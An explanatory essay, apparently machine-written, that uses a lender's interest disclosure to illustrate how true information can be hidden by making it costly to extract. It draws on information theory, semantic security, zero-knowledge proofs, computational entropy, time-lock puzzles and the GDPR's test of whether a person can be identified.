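# Hiding true information by making it too costly to extract

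## What hiding by extraction cost means

Hiding by extraction cost is the practice of telling someone the truth in a form that takes more time, computation or money to decode than that person can spend. The message contains the fact and no lies, but the person doesn't learn the fact from it. Cryptographers study the extreme version, in which decoding would take longer than the age of the universe. Economists study milder versions in contracts and company reports, and philosophers and computer scientists have tried to decide whether any of it amounts to deception. All of this work faces the difficulty that many true statements are hard to read simply because their subject is hard.

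Suppose a lender has to tell a borrower what a £10,000 loan will cost, and the interest will come to £1,250 over two years. The lender could state that figure. It could instead write, on page eleven of the contract, that the borrower repays the £10,000 in twenty-four equal monthly parts and pays, with each part, 1% of the balance still outstanding. Those terms fix the same £1,250, but the borrower has to work out twenty-four balances, take 1% of each and add up the results. Or the lender could encrypt a sentence stating the figure with RSA, a widely used scheme in which anyone can encrypt with a published "public key" but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt quickly. The lender would mix in random filler, so that the borrower couldn't find the amount by encrypting every likely figure and comparing, and then give the borrower the encrypted text and the public key.

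The lender is the *sender* and the borrower is the *reader* (the technical literature says "receiver"). The £1,250 is the *target fact*, written Y in formulas, and whatever the lender hands over is the *message*, written X. The *extraction cost* is the time, computation or money that the reader needs to get Y from X. The *budget* is the highest extraction cost that we assume the reader will accept. For the plain sentence, the extraction cost is a few seconds. For the page-eleven terms, it might be half an hour with a calculator, or one minute for a borrower who notices that the balances fall in equal steps and so add up to £125,000. For the encrypted sentence, a borrower without the private key would need more computing than anyone would spend on a loan.

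### Equal information at unequal cost

The standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another cannot tell these three messages apart. It comes from information theory, which the engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon's theory starts from entropy, H(Y), which is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits. A borrower who thinks that eight interest charges are equally likely faces 3 bits of uncertainty, because three yes-or-no questions would settle the matter. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once the borrower has X. Mutual information is the difference:

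I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The plain sentence leaves only one of the eight possible charges, so it carries 3 bits about Y. The page-eleven terms also leave only one, so they carry 3 bits too. The encrypted sentence carries the same 3 bits, because only one sentence fits that ciphertext and that public key, and a reader with unlimited time could find it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use RSA to make the same point in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Someone with infinite computation and the public key can compute the plain text from the encrypted text and vice versa, so the two have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to an assumption in the definition of entropy. Entropy corresponds to how well a bettor can guess a variable, and the standard definition lets the bettor use prediction schemes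 of any complexity, which no borrower can do.

The measure does get one case right. Suppose the lender uses a one-time pad, scrambling the sentence with a secret random key that is as long as the sentence, used only once and never released. The scrambled message leaves every sentence of that length as likely as it was before, so the mutual information is zero, and unlimited computing would not help. Such a key is rarely practical. According to Xu and colleagues, modern cryptography grew out of Shannon's observation that perfect secrecy is essentially impossible against an adversary with unbounded computation. Cryptographers responded by asking the weaker question of what an adversary with limited resources can find out.

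### The working definition

As a working definition, a message X conceals a fact Y from a reader if the reader cannot get Y from X within the budget.

Cryptographers already define secrecy relative to a reader in this way. For example, *Inaccessible Entropy I* (Haitner, 2020) compares a commitment scheme to a safe in which the sender locks a private message and later opens it. The scheme is *hiding* if the receiver learns nothing about the message while the safe is locked, except with negligible probability. It is *binding* if the sender cannot swap the contents before opening. Each property has a statistical version, which holds against an adversary with unlimited computation, and a computational version, which holds only against feasible adversaries. No scheme can be both statistically hiding and statistically binding, because if only one message fits the locked safe, a receiver with unlimited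 computation can find it by trying every message.

That argument also applies to disclosure in general. A message that determines the target fact can hide it only from readers with limited resources. So anyone who says that a true and complete disclosure conceals something is making a claim about a particular kind of reader, even if they don't name one.

The definition does not specify who that reader is or how much time they have, and whether the information counts as hidden depends on both. The terms on page eleven conceal the £1,250 from a borrower who has forgotten how percentages work, but not from an accountant. A borrower signing at a counter with a queue behind them may have two minutes, while the same borrower at home has the evening. A lender who wants to look honest will therefore assume a patient accountant, while a critic of the lender will assume the borrower in the queue.

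A reader can also get only part of the information. A hurried borrower might multiply 1% a month by twenty-four months and estimate the charge at 24%, or £2,400. That is nearly double the true charge, because the calculation ignores the falling balance, but it does rule out £5,000. A yes-or-no definition of "get" misses this partial gain. Usable information includes it, because it measures how much a message improves the best prediction a given kind of reader can make.

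The last gap, which matters most for blame, is that the definition compares a cost with a budget and ignores what else the sender could have written. The lender in the page-eleven example could have written one short sentence, so most of the borrower's half hour is excess cost, meaning cost above that of the least costly presentation available. Another sender might impose the same half hour with no shorter way to convey the information. Both messages conceal under the definition, but only the lender could be engaging in *obfuscation*, which requires that the sender chose the excess cost because it keeps the reader from the target fact.

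### Falsehood, silence and two kinds of difficulty

People who complain that a disclosure "hid" something may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

- **Saying something false.** The lender writes that the interest will be £600. The borrower understands this at once and believes the wrong figure.
- **Saying nothing.** The lender leaves the interest out. The borrower can study the contract for a year and will not find it.
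- **Saying something true that the reader cannot decode.** The lender hands over the encrypted sentence, or gives the page-eleven terms to someone who has two minutes.
- **Saying something true about a hard subject.** The lender explains, correctly and as clearly as anyone could, how the interest affects the borrower's tax bill. The tax code is complicated, and the lender did not write it.

Mutual information is zero for silence and full for undecodable truth, so it distinguishes the two, but it cannot identify lies. A lender that always quotes exactly half the true charge gives perfect information to a borrower who knows to double the figure. The quote is still a lie because of what it means and what the borrower will take it to mean, and mutual information measures neither.

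Undecodable truth and honest difficulty are much harder to tell apart, because they may take the reader the same amount of work. For example, suppose the target fact is the smallest prime factor of a 600-digit number N. One sender picks two 300-digit primes, multiplies them to get N and publishes the statement "N is not prime". A second sender comes across the same N, runs a fast test that shows it is not prime without revealing any of its factors, and publishes the same statement. The two messages are identical, so the extraction cost is the same for every reader. But the first sender knew the factor and could have published it, while the second knew only that N was not prime.

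These two senders differ in what each knew and what each could have sent instead. Inspecting the message can't reveal that difference, so the evidence has to come from outside it.

A sender who knows the target fact can often make it easy to extract by stating it, and the main charge against the page-eleven lender is that it could have done so. But a plain statement saves the reader work only to the extent that the reader can rely on it. A suspicious borrower who reads "£1,250" will want to check it, which means doing the twenty-four-line sum after all. Checking is easier in the factoring case, where a reader who receives the factor needs only a single division. Stating the fact may also not be enough when the fact is long and intricate, as the tax consequences may be, because even its shortest full statement may exceed the budget.

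### Polynomial time and hardness assumptions

Saying that a reader "cannot" decode something requires a standard of what is feasible, and theoretical computer scientists usually use *polynomial time*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n. For example, the school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes roughly n² steps, so it runs in polynomial time. Trying every combination of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, which grows too fast to be polynomial.

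The gap between polynomial and exponential running times grows quickly with the input size n. At n = 100 and a billion steps per second, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in about a millisecond, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about forty trillion years. Doubling n multiplies the number of steps by eight for the n³ algorithm and squares it for the 2ⁿ algorithm. Theorists therefore treat "polynomial" as a rough synonym for "feasible". This is only a rule of thumb, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but useless in practice, and some algorithms with exponential worst cases work well on the inputs that arise in practice.

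A *hardness assumption* is the hypothesis that no polynomial-time method solves a certain problem. The usual example is factoring. Multiplying two 300-digit primes takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, while recovering them from the product by trial division could take some 10³⁰⁰ attempts. Other methods are far faster, but no published method for ordinary computers runs in polynomial time. Cryptographers then argue by reduction that any fast way of decoding their messages would yield a fast way of solving the hard problem, so if the assumption holds, no fast way of decoding them exists.

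Basically no problem has been proved to be easy to pose and hard to solve in the way that cryptography needs, as benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster*. A related open question is whether P equals NP, that is, whether a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, illustrate it with Sudoku, which may be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96% in late November, after AI systems had proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would not make encryption safe, because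 it would show only that some instances of some problems are hard, and a sender who wants to hide a fact needs the particular message to be hard to decrypt.

A hardness assumption can turn out to be false without lowering any reader's extraction cost. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used hardness assumption. As Cook (2026) summarises it in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis held that deciding whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true takes exponential time in the worst case. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the refutation's own parameters to work out when the new algorithm starts to beat exhaustive search. The better of its two versions is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in any computer.

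The second event had the opposite effect. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. They also note that the weaknesses have always existed. Some encrypted messages were therefore always easier to decode than their senders believed for a reader who knew how, while for everyone else they are as hard to decode as before. Extraction cost depends on the methods a reader has, so an estimate of it can suddenly become outdated. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence in a system should rest on its having withstood rigorous scrutiny. The absence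 of known attacks is weak evidence of security if nobody has tried hard to find one.

### The order of the judgement

Someone who wants to know whether a particular disclosure hides its target fact can proceed in this order.

1. Check that the message is true and that it determines the target fact, at least for a reader with unlimited resources. If it does not, the complaint is about falsehood or silence.
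2. Name the reader and set the budget, with reasons for both.
3. Measure how much the message improves that reader's best prediction of the target fact.
4. If the message supplies premises and leaves the conclusion to the reader, count the cost of drawing the conclusion.
5. Look for a cheaper presentation that the sender could have given.
6. Where one existed, look for evidence that the sender passed it over in order to keep the reader from the fact. Without such evidence the charge of obfuscation or deception does not stand, however high the cost.
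7. Try the message on people like the reader named in step 2, and on language models where they are a fair stand-in or are themselves the readers.

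## True statements that no reader can decode

A lender that encrypts the interest charge has made it about as hard to extract as possible. This case is in some ways easier to judge than the page-eleven terms, because cryptographers have defined exactly what it means for a reader to learn nothing from a message. There are two different ways to encrypt a true statement, and only one needs a definition based on how much computation it takes to decode.

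### No information, or all of it

Take a single yes-or-no fact: whether the interest exceeds £1,000. The lender writes 1 for yes and 0 for no. To use a one-time pad, it flips a fair coin in private, sends the bit unchanged on heads and sends the opposite bit on tails. A borrower who receives a 1 can reason that either the answer is yes and the coin landed heads, or the answer is no and it landed tails. Heads and tails were equally likely, so the 1 favours neither answer. A borrower who put the chance of "yes" at 70% should leave it at 70%. Shannon called this condition perfect secrecy:

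Pr[Y = y | X = x] = Pr[Y = y] for every possible fact y and message x

If a court later asks how the coin landed, the lender can give whichever answer suits it, because the 1 on the page fits both heads and tails. With a longer pad, it could choose any sentence of the right length and calculate a key that turns the scrambled text into that sentence. The padded message therefore does not determine the target fact, so a borrower who gets one has the same complaint as a borrower who gets nothing.

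*Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) describes a public-key scheme that encrypts one bit at a time. The lender multiplies two secret primes to get n, then publishes n and a number y that is not a square modulo n, meaning that no square leaves the remainder y when divided by n. The lender picks a y that the standard quick test for squares does not identify as a non-square. To encrypt a 0, the lender picks a random number x and sends the remainder when x² is divided by n. To encrypt a 1, it sends the remainder when y·x² is divided by n.

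With the toy primes 7 and 11, n is 77 and y can be 6. To encrypt a 1 using x = 5, the lender computes 6 × 25 = 150 and sends 73, the remainder after dividing by 77. Someone who knows the primes can divide 73 by 7, which leaves 3. Squares leave only 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, so 73 is not a square modulo 77 and the bit is 1. Anyone can factor 77, but with an n of 600 digits, the scheme relies on the assumption that no efficient method can tell squares from non-squares without the primes.

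Every number the lender might send is either a square modulo n or not, so it determines the bit. The number 73 therefore contains all the information about the answer, but the borrower learns as little from it as from the padded bit, which contains none.

### Semantic security

Encryption must hide parts of a message as well as the whole, because a part may be all the reader needs. Goldwasser and Micali's example is a card game played over the telephone with encrypted cards. Richard Lipton had shown that an earlier scheme let an opponent easily compute one bit of information about a hidden card. Every scheme that always encrypts the same text in the same way leaks some information like this. For instance, whether the encrypted text is an even number depends only on the plain text, and anyone can check it. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme therefore draws a new random number for each bit.

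They define security by comparing guessing games. Suppose a borrower thinks eight interest charges are equally likely, and five of the eight exceed £1,000. In the first game the borrower sees nothing and has to say whether the charge exceeds £1,000. The best strategy is to say yes, which wins 62.5% of the time. In the harder version, the borrower studies the public key, chooses any question they like about the charge, receives the encrypted charge and then answers. The scheme is *semantically secure* if no efficient strategy wins this game noticeably more often than the best blind guess at the same question. In symbols, for a message m, its encryption α, a question f and any efficient guesser C:

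Pr[C(α) = f(m)] ≤ max_v Pr[f(m) = v] + negligible

"Negligible" means the term shrinks faster than 1/k^c for every constant c as the key length k grows. The question f can be anything, including one whose answer nobody could compute even with the plain text. Goldwasser and Micali describe the result as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy.

There is an equivalent idea that is easier to work with. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, imagine handing a judge a sample from one of two sources, U or V, and asking for a verdict of 0 or 1. The sources are *computationally indistinguishable* if every judge with limited time gives the verdict 1 about equally often for both:

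|Pr[C(U) = 1] − Pr[C(V) = 1]| < k^(−c) for every constant c, once k is large enough

The judge C is a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, and its number of gates measures how much computing it does. With the one-time pad, encryptions of 0 and of 1 are both fair coin flips, so no judge can tell them apart, however many gates it has. With the squares scheme, only judges with a limited number of gates fail.

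Goldwasser and Micali proved that an encryption scheme is semantically secure if no efficient algorithm can find two messages whose encryptions another efficient algorithm can tell apart. Roughly, if an algorithm guesses something about a message better with the encrypted text than without it, its answers must differ between messages, and sampling those answers can find two messages whose encryptions it tells apart.

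Goldwasser and Micali then showed that their own scheme passes this test. Suppose a judge answers 1 on 60% of the encryptions of one twenty-bit message and on 40% of the encryptions of another, and the two messages differ in ten places. If the first message is changed into the second one bit at a time, the ten changes together move the judge's rate by twenty points, so at least one of them moves it by two points or more. Anyone who wants to know whether a number is a square modulo n can put that number in the place of that one bit, encrypt the other nineteen bits normally, and use the judge's answer to guess. The guess will be right slightly more often than a coin toss. So a borrower who could tell two encrypted charges apart could also make progress on recognizing squares modulo n, which Goldwasser and Micali assume nobody can do efficiently.

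### What the reader could have produced alone

A more general way to show that a reader learns nothing from a message comes from *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince the reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Goldwasser and colleagues introduced these proofs using the same squares problem.

Suppose the lender has published an encrypted bit c and wants to prove that it is a 0, so the interest is at most £1,000, without giving away the primes. That means proving that c is a square modulo n. They go through the following round, say, twenty times:

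1. The lender picks a random r and sends u, the remainder of r².
2. The borrower flips a coin and announces the result.
3. On heads, the lender reveals a square root of u. On tails, it reveals a square root of u·c.
4. The borrower squares the answer to check it.

If c is not a square, then u and u·c cannot both be squares, so a cheating lender gets caught at least half the time in each round. The lender's chance of going undetected for twenty rounds is less than one in a million.

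The borrower is now convinced, but what else have they learned? They could have written the whole record of the conversation by themselves. They flip the coin first and pick a random w. On heads they set u to w², and on tails they set u to w² divided by c, modulo n. In both cases w is a correct answer, and the record looks exactly like a real one. So nothing in the lender's answers could help the borrower compute anything they couldn't compute before, except for the fact that c is a square. (The forged record proves nothing to its author, who knew the coin before choosing u.)

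Goldwasser and colleagues turned this into a definition. An exchange is zero-knowledge if, for every efficient reader, an efficient simulator working without the sender can produce something computationally indistinguishable from what the reader saw. This must hold even for readers who cheat, for example by choosing the "coin" to suit u, and for those who have outside information. Outside information matters for disclosure because a message that is useless by itself may be very useful to a reader who also has last year's contract.

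The same argument applies to the lender's encrypted interest charge. The borrower has the public key, so they can encrypt a made-up figure of the same length, and no efficient test can distinguish the result from what the lender sent. The lender has therefore given the borrower nothing they couldn't have made themselves, as long as nobody releases the private key. Once the key is released, the lender's ciphertext decrypts to £1,250 and the borrower's decrypts to the made-up figure.

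### Two ways to count hidden bits

Indistinguishability either holds or fails. Cryptographers also measure how many bits of a fact stay hidden from a reader with limited computing power, and the two main measures give different values for some messages.

Both start from min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the chance that the best single guess is right. Eight equally likely charges have 3 bits of min-entropy. For a reader who has a message X, one averages the chance of the best guess over all the messages that might arrive:

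H̃∞(Y|X) = −log₂ E_x [max_y Pr(Y = y | X = x)]

For the encrypted charge this is zero, because a reader with unlimited time always guesses right.

*HILL entropy* takes its name from the initials of Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby. The version for a reader who holds a message comes from Hsiao, Lu and Reyzin (2007), in *Conditional Computational Entropy, or Toward Separating Pseudoentropy from Compressibility*. Y has k bits of HILL entropy given X if there is a stand-in Y′ that really does have k bits of min-entropy given X, and no circuit of size s can tell the pair (Y, X) from the pair (Y′, X) with an advantage above ε. *Unpredictability entropy*, which Hsiao and colleagues introduced, asks for less. In its simplest form, Y has k bits if every circuit C of size s satisfies

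Pr[C(X) = Y] ≤ 2^(−k)

The encrypted charge has 3 bits of both unpredictability entropy and HILL entropy, up to a negligible difference. The two measures differ for the smallest prime factor of the 600-digit number N. If factoring is hard, no reader with feasible computing power can find this factor, so its unpredictability entropy is high. Its HILL entropy is almost zero, because any reader can check a proposed factor with one division. A substitute with even one bit of min-entropy would be wrong at least half the time, and the division would reveal the error. Hsiao and colleagues proved that HILL entropy always implies at least as much unpredictability entropy, and used an example of this kind to show that the converse is false.

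Unpredictability entropy measures whether the reader can find the fact, while HILL entropy also measures whether the reader could recognise it. The difference matters when someone leaks the fact. If a sender built N from two primes and an employee tells a reporter one of them, the reporter can immediately check it against the published N. If an employee of the lender says that the interest is £1,250, the reporter can't check that figure against the encrypted charge, so the lender can deny it.

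Being able to check guesses also helps a reader when there are few possibilities to try. The lender mixed random filler into its RSA message because, without it, a reader could find the fact in eight guesses. *Condensed Unpredictability* (Skórski, Golovnev and Pietrzak, 2015) defines a stricter measure, list-unpredictability, for readers who can test their guesses, and notes that it can be much smaller than the ordinary one. The paper also shows that the gap between HILL and unpredictability entropy closes when the fact is almost as unpredictable as a random string of the same length. The size of the circuits this result covers falls exponentially with the number of bits by which the fact's unpredictability falls short of its length.

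The two counts also behave differently when disclosures accumulate. With min-entropy, m extra bits can reduce the hidden amount by at most m bits. The same limit holds for unpredictability entropy in its simplest form, because a reader who lacks the extra bits can guess them and be right with probability 2^(−m). HILL entropy has no such limit. *Modulus Computational Entropy* (Skórski, 2013) reports a counterexample by Krenn and colleagues in which a single extra bit makes HILL-type entropy fall sharply. A very short second document could therefore make a leaked fact much easier to confirm, even if it barely helps anyone work the fact out, so checking each disclosure separately is not enough.

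### Time-lock puzzles

Semantic security is poorly suited to setting how much work a reader must do to extract a message. It protects against every polynomial-time reader, but only in the limit of long keys, and it doesn't guarantee any particular number of hours. A sender may want a message that anyone can open with about a month of computation. *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (Rivest, Shamir and Wagner, 1996) shows how to make one.

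Rivest and colleagues reject the obvious way to hide a message for a month, which is to encrypt it with a key so short that one computer could try every key in that time. A thousand computers could split the keys between them and finish a thousand times sooner, and even a single computer might find the right key on the first day.

Their own method replaces the search with a chain of squarings. The sender multiplies two secret primes p and q to get n, and picks a starting number a and a number of steps t. The reader has to square a, take the remainder on division by n, square that, and so on t times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so buying more computers barely helps. The final number unlocks the key to the message. The sender knows p and q, so it can get the same number faster by computing e, the remainder of 2^t on division by (p − 1)(q − 1), and then the remainder of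 a^e on division by n.

With n = 77, a = 2 and t = 10, the reader squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. The reader's numbers repeat because 77 is tiny. With large random primes, the cycle is far too long to be useful. A thirty-day lock against a machine that does a million squarings a second requires about 2.6 trillion squarings from the reader, while the sender needs roughly two thousand for a 600-digit n.

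In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015) state the modern requirement that the sender can make the puzzle quickly and that the solution stays hidden from anyone who computes for significantly less than a set time t, even with many processors in parallel.

Rivest and colleagues acknowledge the method's practical limits. The delay begins only when someone starts computing, so a ten-year puzzle left untouched for five years opens fifteen years after it was made. Faster machines finish sooner, and the time needed falls as hardware improves. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best suited to puzzles of under a month. People do sometimes finish the computation, though. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest congratulated two separate solvers of LCS35, a puzzle from the 1990s.

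Suppose the lender puts the interest charge in a time-lock puzzle that takes thirty days to solve, and the borrower has fourteen days to cancel the loan. The charge is hidden while the borrower can still cancel, although a borrower who leaves a computer running can read it after a month. The time lock fits the definition of obfuscation almost perfectly, since nearly all the work of extracting the charge is excess and the sender chose it to keep the reader out. But Rivest and colleagues propose uses for time locks that few people would object to, such as sealing a bid until an auction closes or locking a diary for fifty years. Nobody is entitled to read the bid before the auction ends. So whether obfuscation is wrong, even when it is deliberate and provable, depends on what the reader was entitled to know and when.

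### Is publishing a ciphertext honest?

The first distinction is whether the reader can tell that a message is hidden. Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) lists "concealment systems", such as invisible ink, as a separate type of secrecy system, now called *steganography*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cryptography, which conceals a message's content, from steganography, which conceals its existence. In the standard example, two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads. The warden would stop an encrypted letter even without being able to read the plan, so the letters have to look innocent.

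A sender who openly publishes a ciphertext has a decent defence against the charge of deception. If a lender encrypts the interest terms of a loan, the borrower can see that something is being kept back and doesn't form a false belief about the interest. They can demand the key, go to another lender or assume the worst. The essay *Time-lock encryption* discusses a case in which WikiLeaks published an encrypted file and kept the key. Whatever one thinks of the tactic, anyone who downloaded the file could see that they couldn't read it, so it didn't deceive them about what WikiLeaks had disclosed. WikiLeaks was refusing to share the contents, and people are generally allowed to refuse to tell strangers things.

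The defence fails if the lender had a duty to tell the borrower the interest. By the simulation argument, the borrower could have produced an equivalent text without the lender, because no efficient reader can tell the ciphertext from random text of the same length. If sending the ciphertext counted as disclosure, sending random text would too, and the duty would be useless. The borrower should therefore treat the encrypted charge as a blank page, and if the lender describes the pack as containing "all charges", that description is misleading in the ordinary way.

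Unlike a blank page, a ciphertext ties the lender to a figure. If the key comes out in court, the text decrypts to £1,250 and the lender can't claim it said £600. This is a reason to prefer an ordinary ciphertext to one made with a one-time pad, which could be decrypted to anything. But the ciphertext protects the borrower only after the event, and only if it contains a real figure. Rivest and colleagues raise the same problem about one of their timed-release schemes, where an observer can't check that the published material encrypts anything in particular, so the hidden message could be junk.

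Zero-knowledge proofs offer a way around this. Goldwasser and colleagues report that if secure encryption exists, every statement whose proof a reader could check efficiently also has a zero-knowledge proof. A lender could therefore prove that the sealed figure is below a legal cap without revealing it. The lender would be disclosing that the charge is legal while openly refusing to disclose the amount, so a borrower entitled to know the amount would still not have it.

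Open encryption comes close to covert hiding when the reader doesn't recognise the ciphertext. If the lender prints the encrypted charge at the foot of the contract, where it looks like a reference number, most borrowers will not realise that it contains anything. The effect is close to steganography, even though the text is in full view. Whether a sender has encrypted something openly therefore depends on the reader, as does how hard the information is to extract. A lender who wants credit for openness should say in plain words what it has encrypted.

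Obfuscation is easy to tell from honest difficulty when the sentence is encrypted. Whoever encrypted it already had a readable version, so no one can blame the borrower's trouble on the complexity of loans. Encryption is also less deceptive than the page-eleven terms in one respect, because a borrower looking at a labelled ciphertext knows that they don't know the interest, while one who multiplies 1% by twenty-four months thinks they do and is wrong by £1,150.

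## Choosing the reader and the budget

Nobody without the key can read a properly encrypted interest charge, so a critic of the lender hardly needs to specify a reader. But an accountant can work out the £1,250 from the page-eleven terms in a minute, while a borrower with a queue behind them comes up with £2,400 or no figure at all. Anyone judging that contract therefore has to choose a reader first, and the choice mostly determines the verdict.

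Extreme choices of reader and budget make it useless to ask whether information is hidden. If the reader gives up at the first unfamiliar word, the results of every organic chemistry paper count as hidden. A truthful sender facing a reader with unlimited time and computing power can hide things only by leaving them out.

### Who the reader could be

The person who received the message is a fair standard for judging concealment when the sender knows something relevant about them, for example that they don't speak English. A borrower signs the loan and pays the interest, and it doesn't help them that someone else would have understood the terms. A clerk at a counter can even check by asking the borrower what they think the loan will cost. But a lender with fifty thousand borrowers doesn't know how each of them reads, and a few will misread whatever it writes, for example by taking "Interest: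 £1,250" for a monthly figure. If such a misreading were enough to make the sentence a concealment, no lender could avoid concealing.

A sender can plan for the average member of the audience instead, and can try out a draft on a sample. But a draft can pass this test even when a large minority of readers fails to find the information. Suppose six borrowers in ten work out the charge from page eleven. The typical borrower succeeds, so the terms pass, yet 20,000 of the 50,000 borrowers don't know what they are paying. A lender that makes most of its profit from those 20,000 would benefit from this test. A regulator could require that nine in ten succeed, but would then have to justify that threshold. It's also easy to overrate the average borrower, since multiplying 1% by twenty-four is a natural mistake.

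Some messages are meant for experts, and a table of drug interactions written for pharmacists doesn't conceal anything from the rest of us. Experts can also read on other people's behalf. If one analyst works out what a company's accounts show and publishes the answer, any investor can learn it by buying a newspaper. This works for large listed companies because banks pay analysts to read their reports, but not for a loan contract that only one household has.

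Cryptographers assume the best-equipped reader they can think of. Overestimating the reader makes sense for keeping a secret, because a single successful attacker is enough to lose it. It is absurd as a standard for disclosure, because the lender could then defend page eleven by pointing out that an intelligence agency would have no trouble with it. Someone who has to get a fact across should underestimate the reader instead.

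Any of these readers might also have an AI tool. A borrower can photograph page eleven and ask a language model what the loan will cost, which might cut the time needed to work it out from half an hour to a minute. If people do read contracts this way, a standard that ignores it will overstate how much is concealed. But borrowers will only ask if they suspect they are missing something, and one who has already multiplied 1% by twenty-four thinks they have the answer. The tool may also get the sum wrong, and a borrower who needed it would have trouble noticing. And if a model can turn the terms into one plain sentence for a penny, the lender could have run it once and printed the sentence, instead of leaving fifty thousand borrowers to do it separately. Better tools therefore weaken the lender's excuse for not having used them.

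The choice of reader is partly a choice of budget. A borrower who will spend £60 on advice can hire an accountant for an hour, and is then about as good a reader as an accountant. The fee becomes part of the extraction cost. But the borrower at the counter has only two minutes, which is too little time to get an accountant's help, however much they would pay.

### Minutes and pounds instead of polynomials

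Most cryptographic definitions allow the reader any polynomial-time method. This budget is asymptotic, which means it limits how the work may grow as messages get longer but not the work on any particular message. Theorists use it partly because whether the information counts as hidden then doesn't depend on whose computer the reader uses. Also, running a polynomial-time procedure a polynomial number of times still takes polynomial time, so theorists can combine proofs about small components into proofs about large systems.

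Measuring how the work of reading grows with length is no use for judging a single contract, though, because a contract has only one length. One program even extracts the interest from this particular contract instantly, by printing "£1,250" whatever the input.

Judging a contract by how extraction time grows across a family of ever longer contracts gives the wrong answers. Suppose the lender states the charge in plain English, on an unmarked page in a pack of 10,000 pages. Reading time is proportional to length, so by a polynomial standard the lender has hidden nothing, yet at two minutes a page the borrower may need 333 hours. Now suppose the lender encrypts the charge with a 20-bit key. Trying every key takes exponential time in the length of the key, so the same standard classes the search as infeasible. But there are only about a million keys, and a computer that tries a billion a second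 finishes in a millisecond.

A concrete budget avoids both errors. Given an amount of work t and a probability ε, we can say that the message hides the fact if no method available to the reader finds it with probability above ε using at most t. Hsiao and colleagues' entropy measures already have roughly this form, with circuit size as the limit on work. For a borrower, t would be in minutes or pounds, and for a language model it could be in tokens, the fragments of words that models process and providers charge for.

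Someone still has to choose the budget t. One sensible approach is to base it on what the fact is worth to the reader. If a borrower's time is worth £15 an hour, half an hour of arithmetic costs £7.50, which is worthwhile if knowing the charge would lead them to a loan that is £200 cheaper. But the borrower can't know that before doing the arithmetic. They also have other documents to read. Someone who gets twenty a month and needs half an hour for each faces ten hours of decoding, so a budget that is fair for one sender may be absurd when every sender uses it.

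Any particular time limit will be a bit arbitrary, since it is odd to let a document pass at 29 minutes and fail at 31. But people can argue about whether borrowers have 30 minutes and collect evidence on it, which they can't do for the assumption that borrowers are limited to polynomial-time computation.

### How the law chooses

Lawmakers have long had to specify readers, because several kinds of law depend on whether someone could have got a fact out of a document. The readers they specify differ a lot.

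#### Identifying people in data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, protects information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. A court therefore has to decide whether a reader could work out a person's identity from a record. Recital 26, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, sets the standard. As reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, it takes into account all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the controller (the organisation in charge of the data) "or by another person". Which means are reasonably likely depends on objective factors such as the cost and time needed, given current technology and how it is developing. These factors give the reader a concrete budget, although the recital doesn't put a number on it.

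The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) applied the equivalent rule for EU institutions in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each labelled with a random 33-digit code instead of a name. Only the SRB could match codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data for everyone, simply because the information linking codes to people existed.

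The court disagreed. A means of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take "a disproportionate effort in terms of time, cost and labour". The same comments could therefore be personal data for the SRB but anonymous for Deloitte, provided that Deloitte couldn't work out who wrote them, even by cross-checking other sources.

The complaint in the case, however, was that the SRB hadn't told people where their comments might go. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the SRB owed commenters that information when it collected their data. The court therefore judged identifiability at that moment and from the SRB's point of view rather than Deloitte's. Two duties concerning the same data can thus require considering different readers.

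In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a body of privacy regulators, lists people who might try to identify someone, including neighbours, rogue employees, investigative journalists, foreign intelligence agencies and criminals. In one example, a company shares data with a business partner that lacks the skill to identify anyone but could easily hire a firm that has it. The EDPB counts the firm's technique among the partner's own means. The borrower who can spend £60 on an accountant is in the same position.

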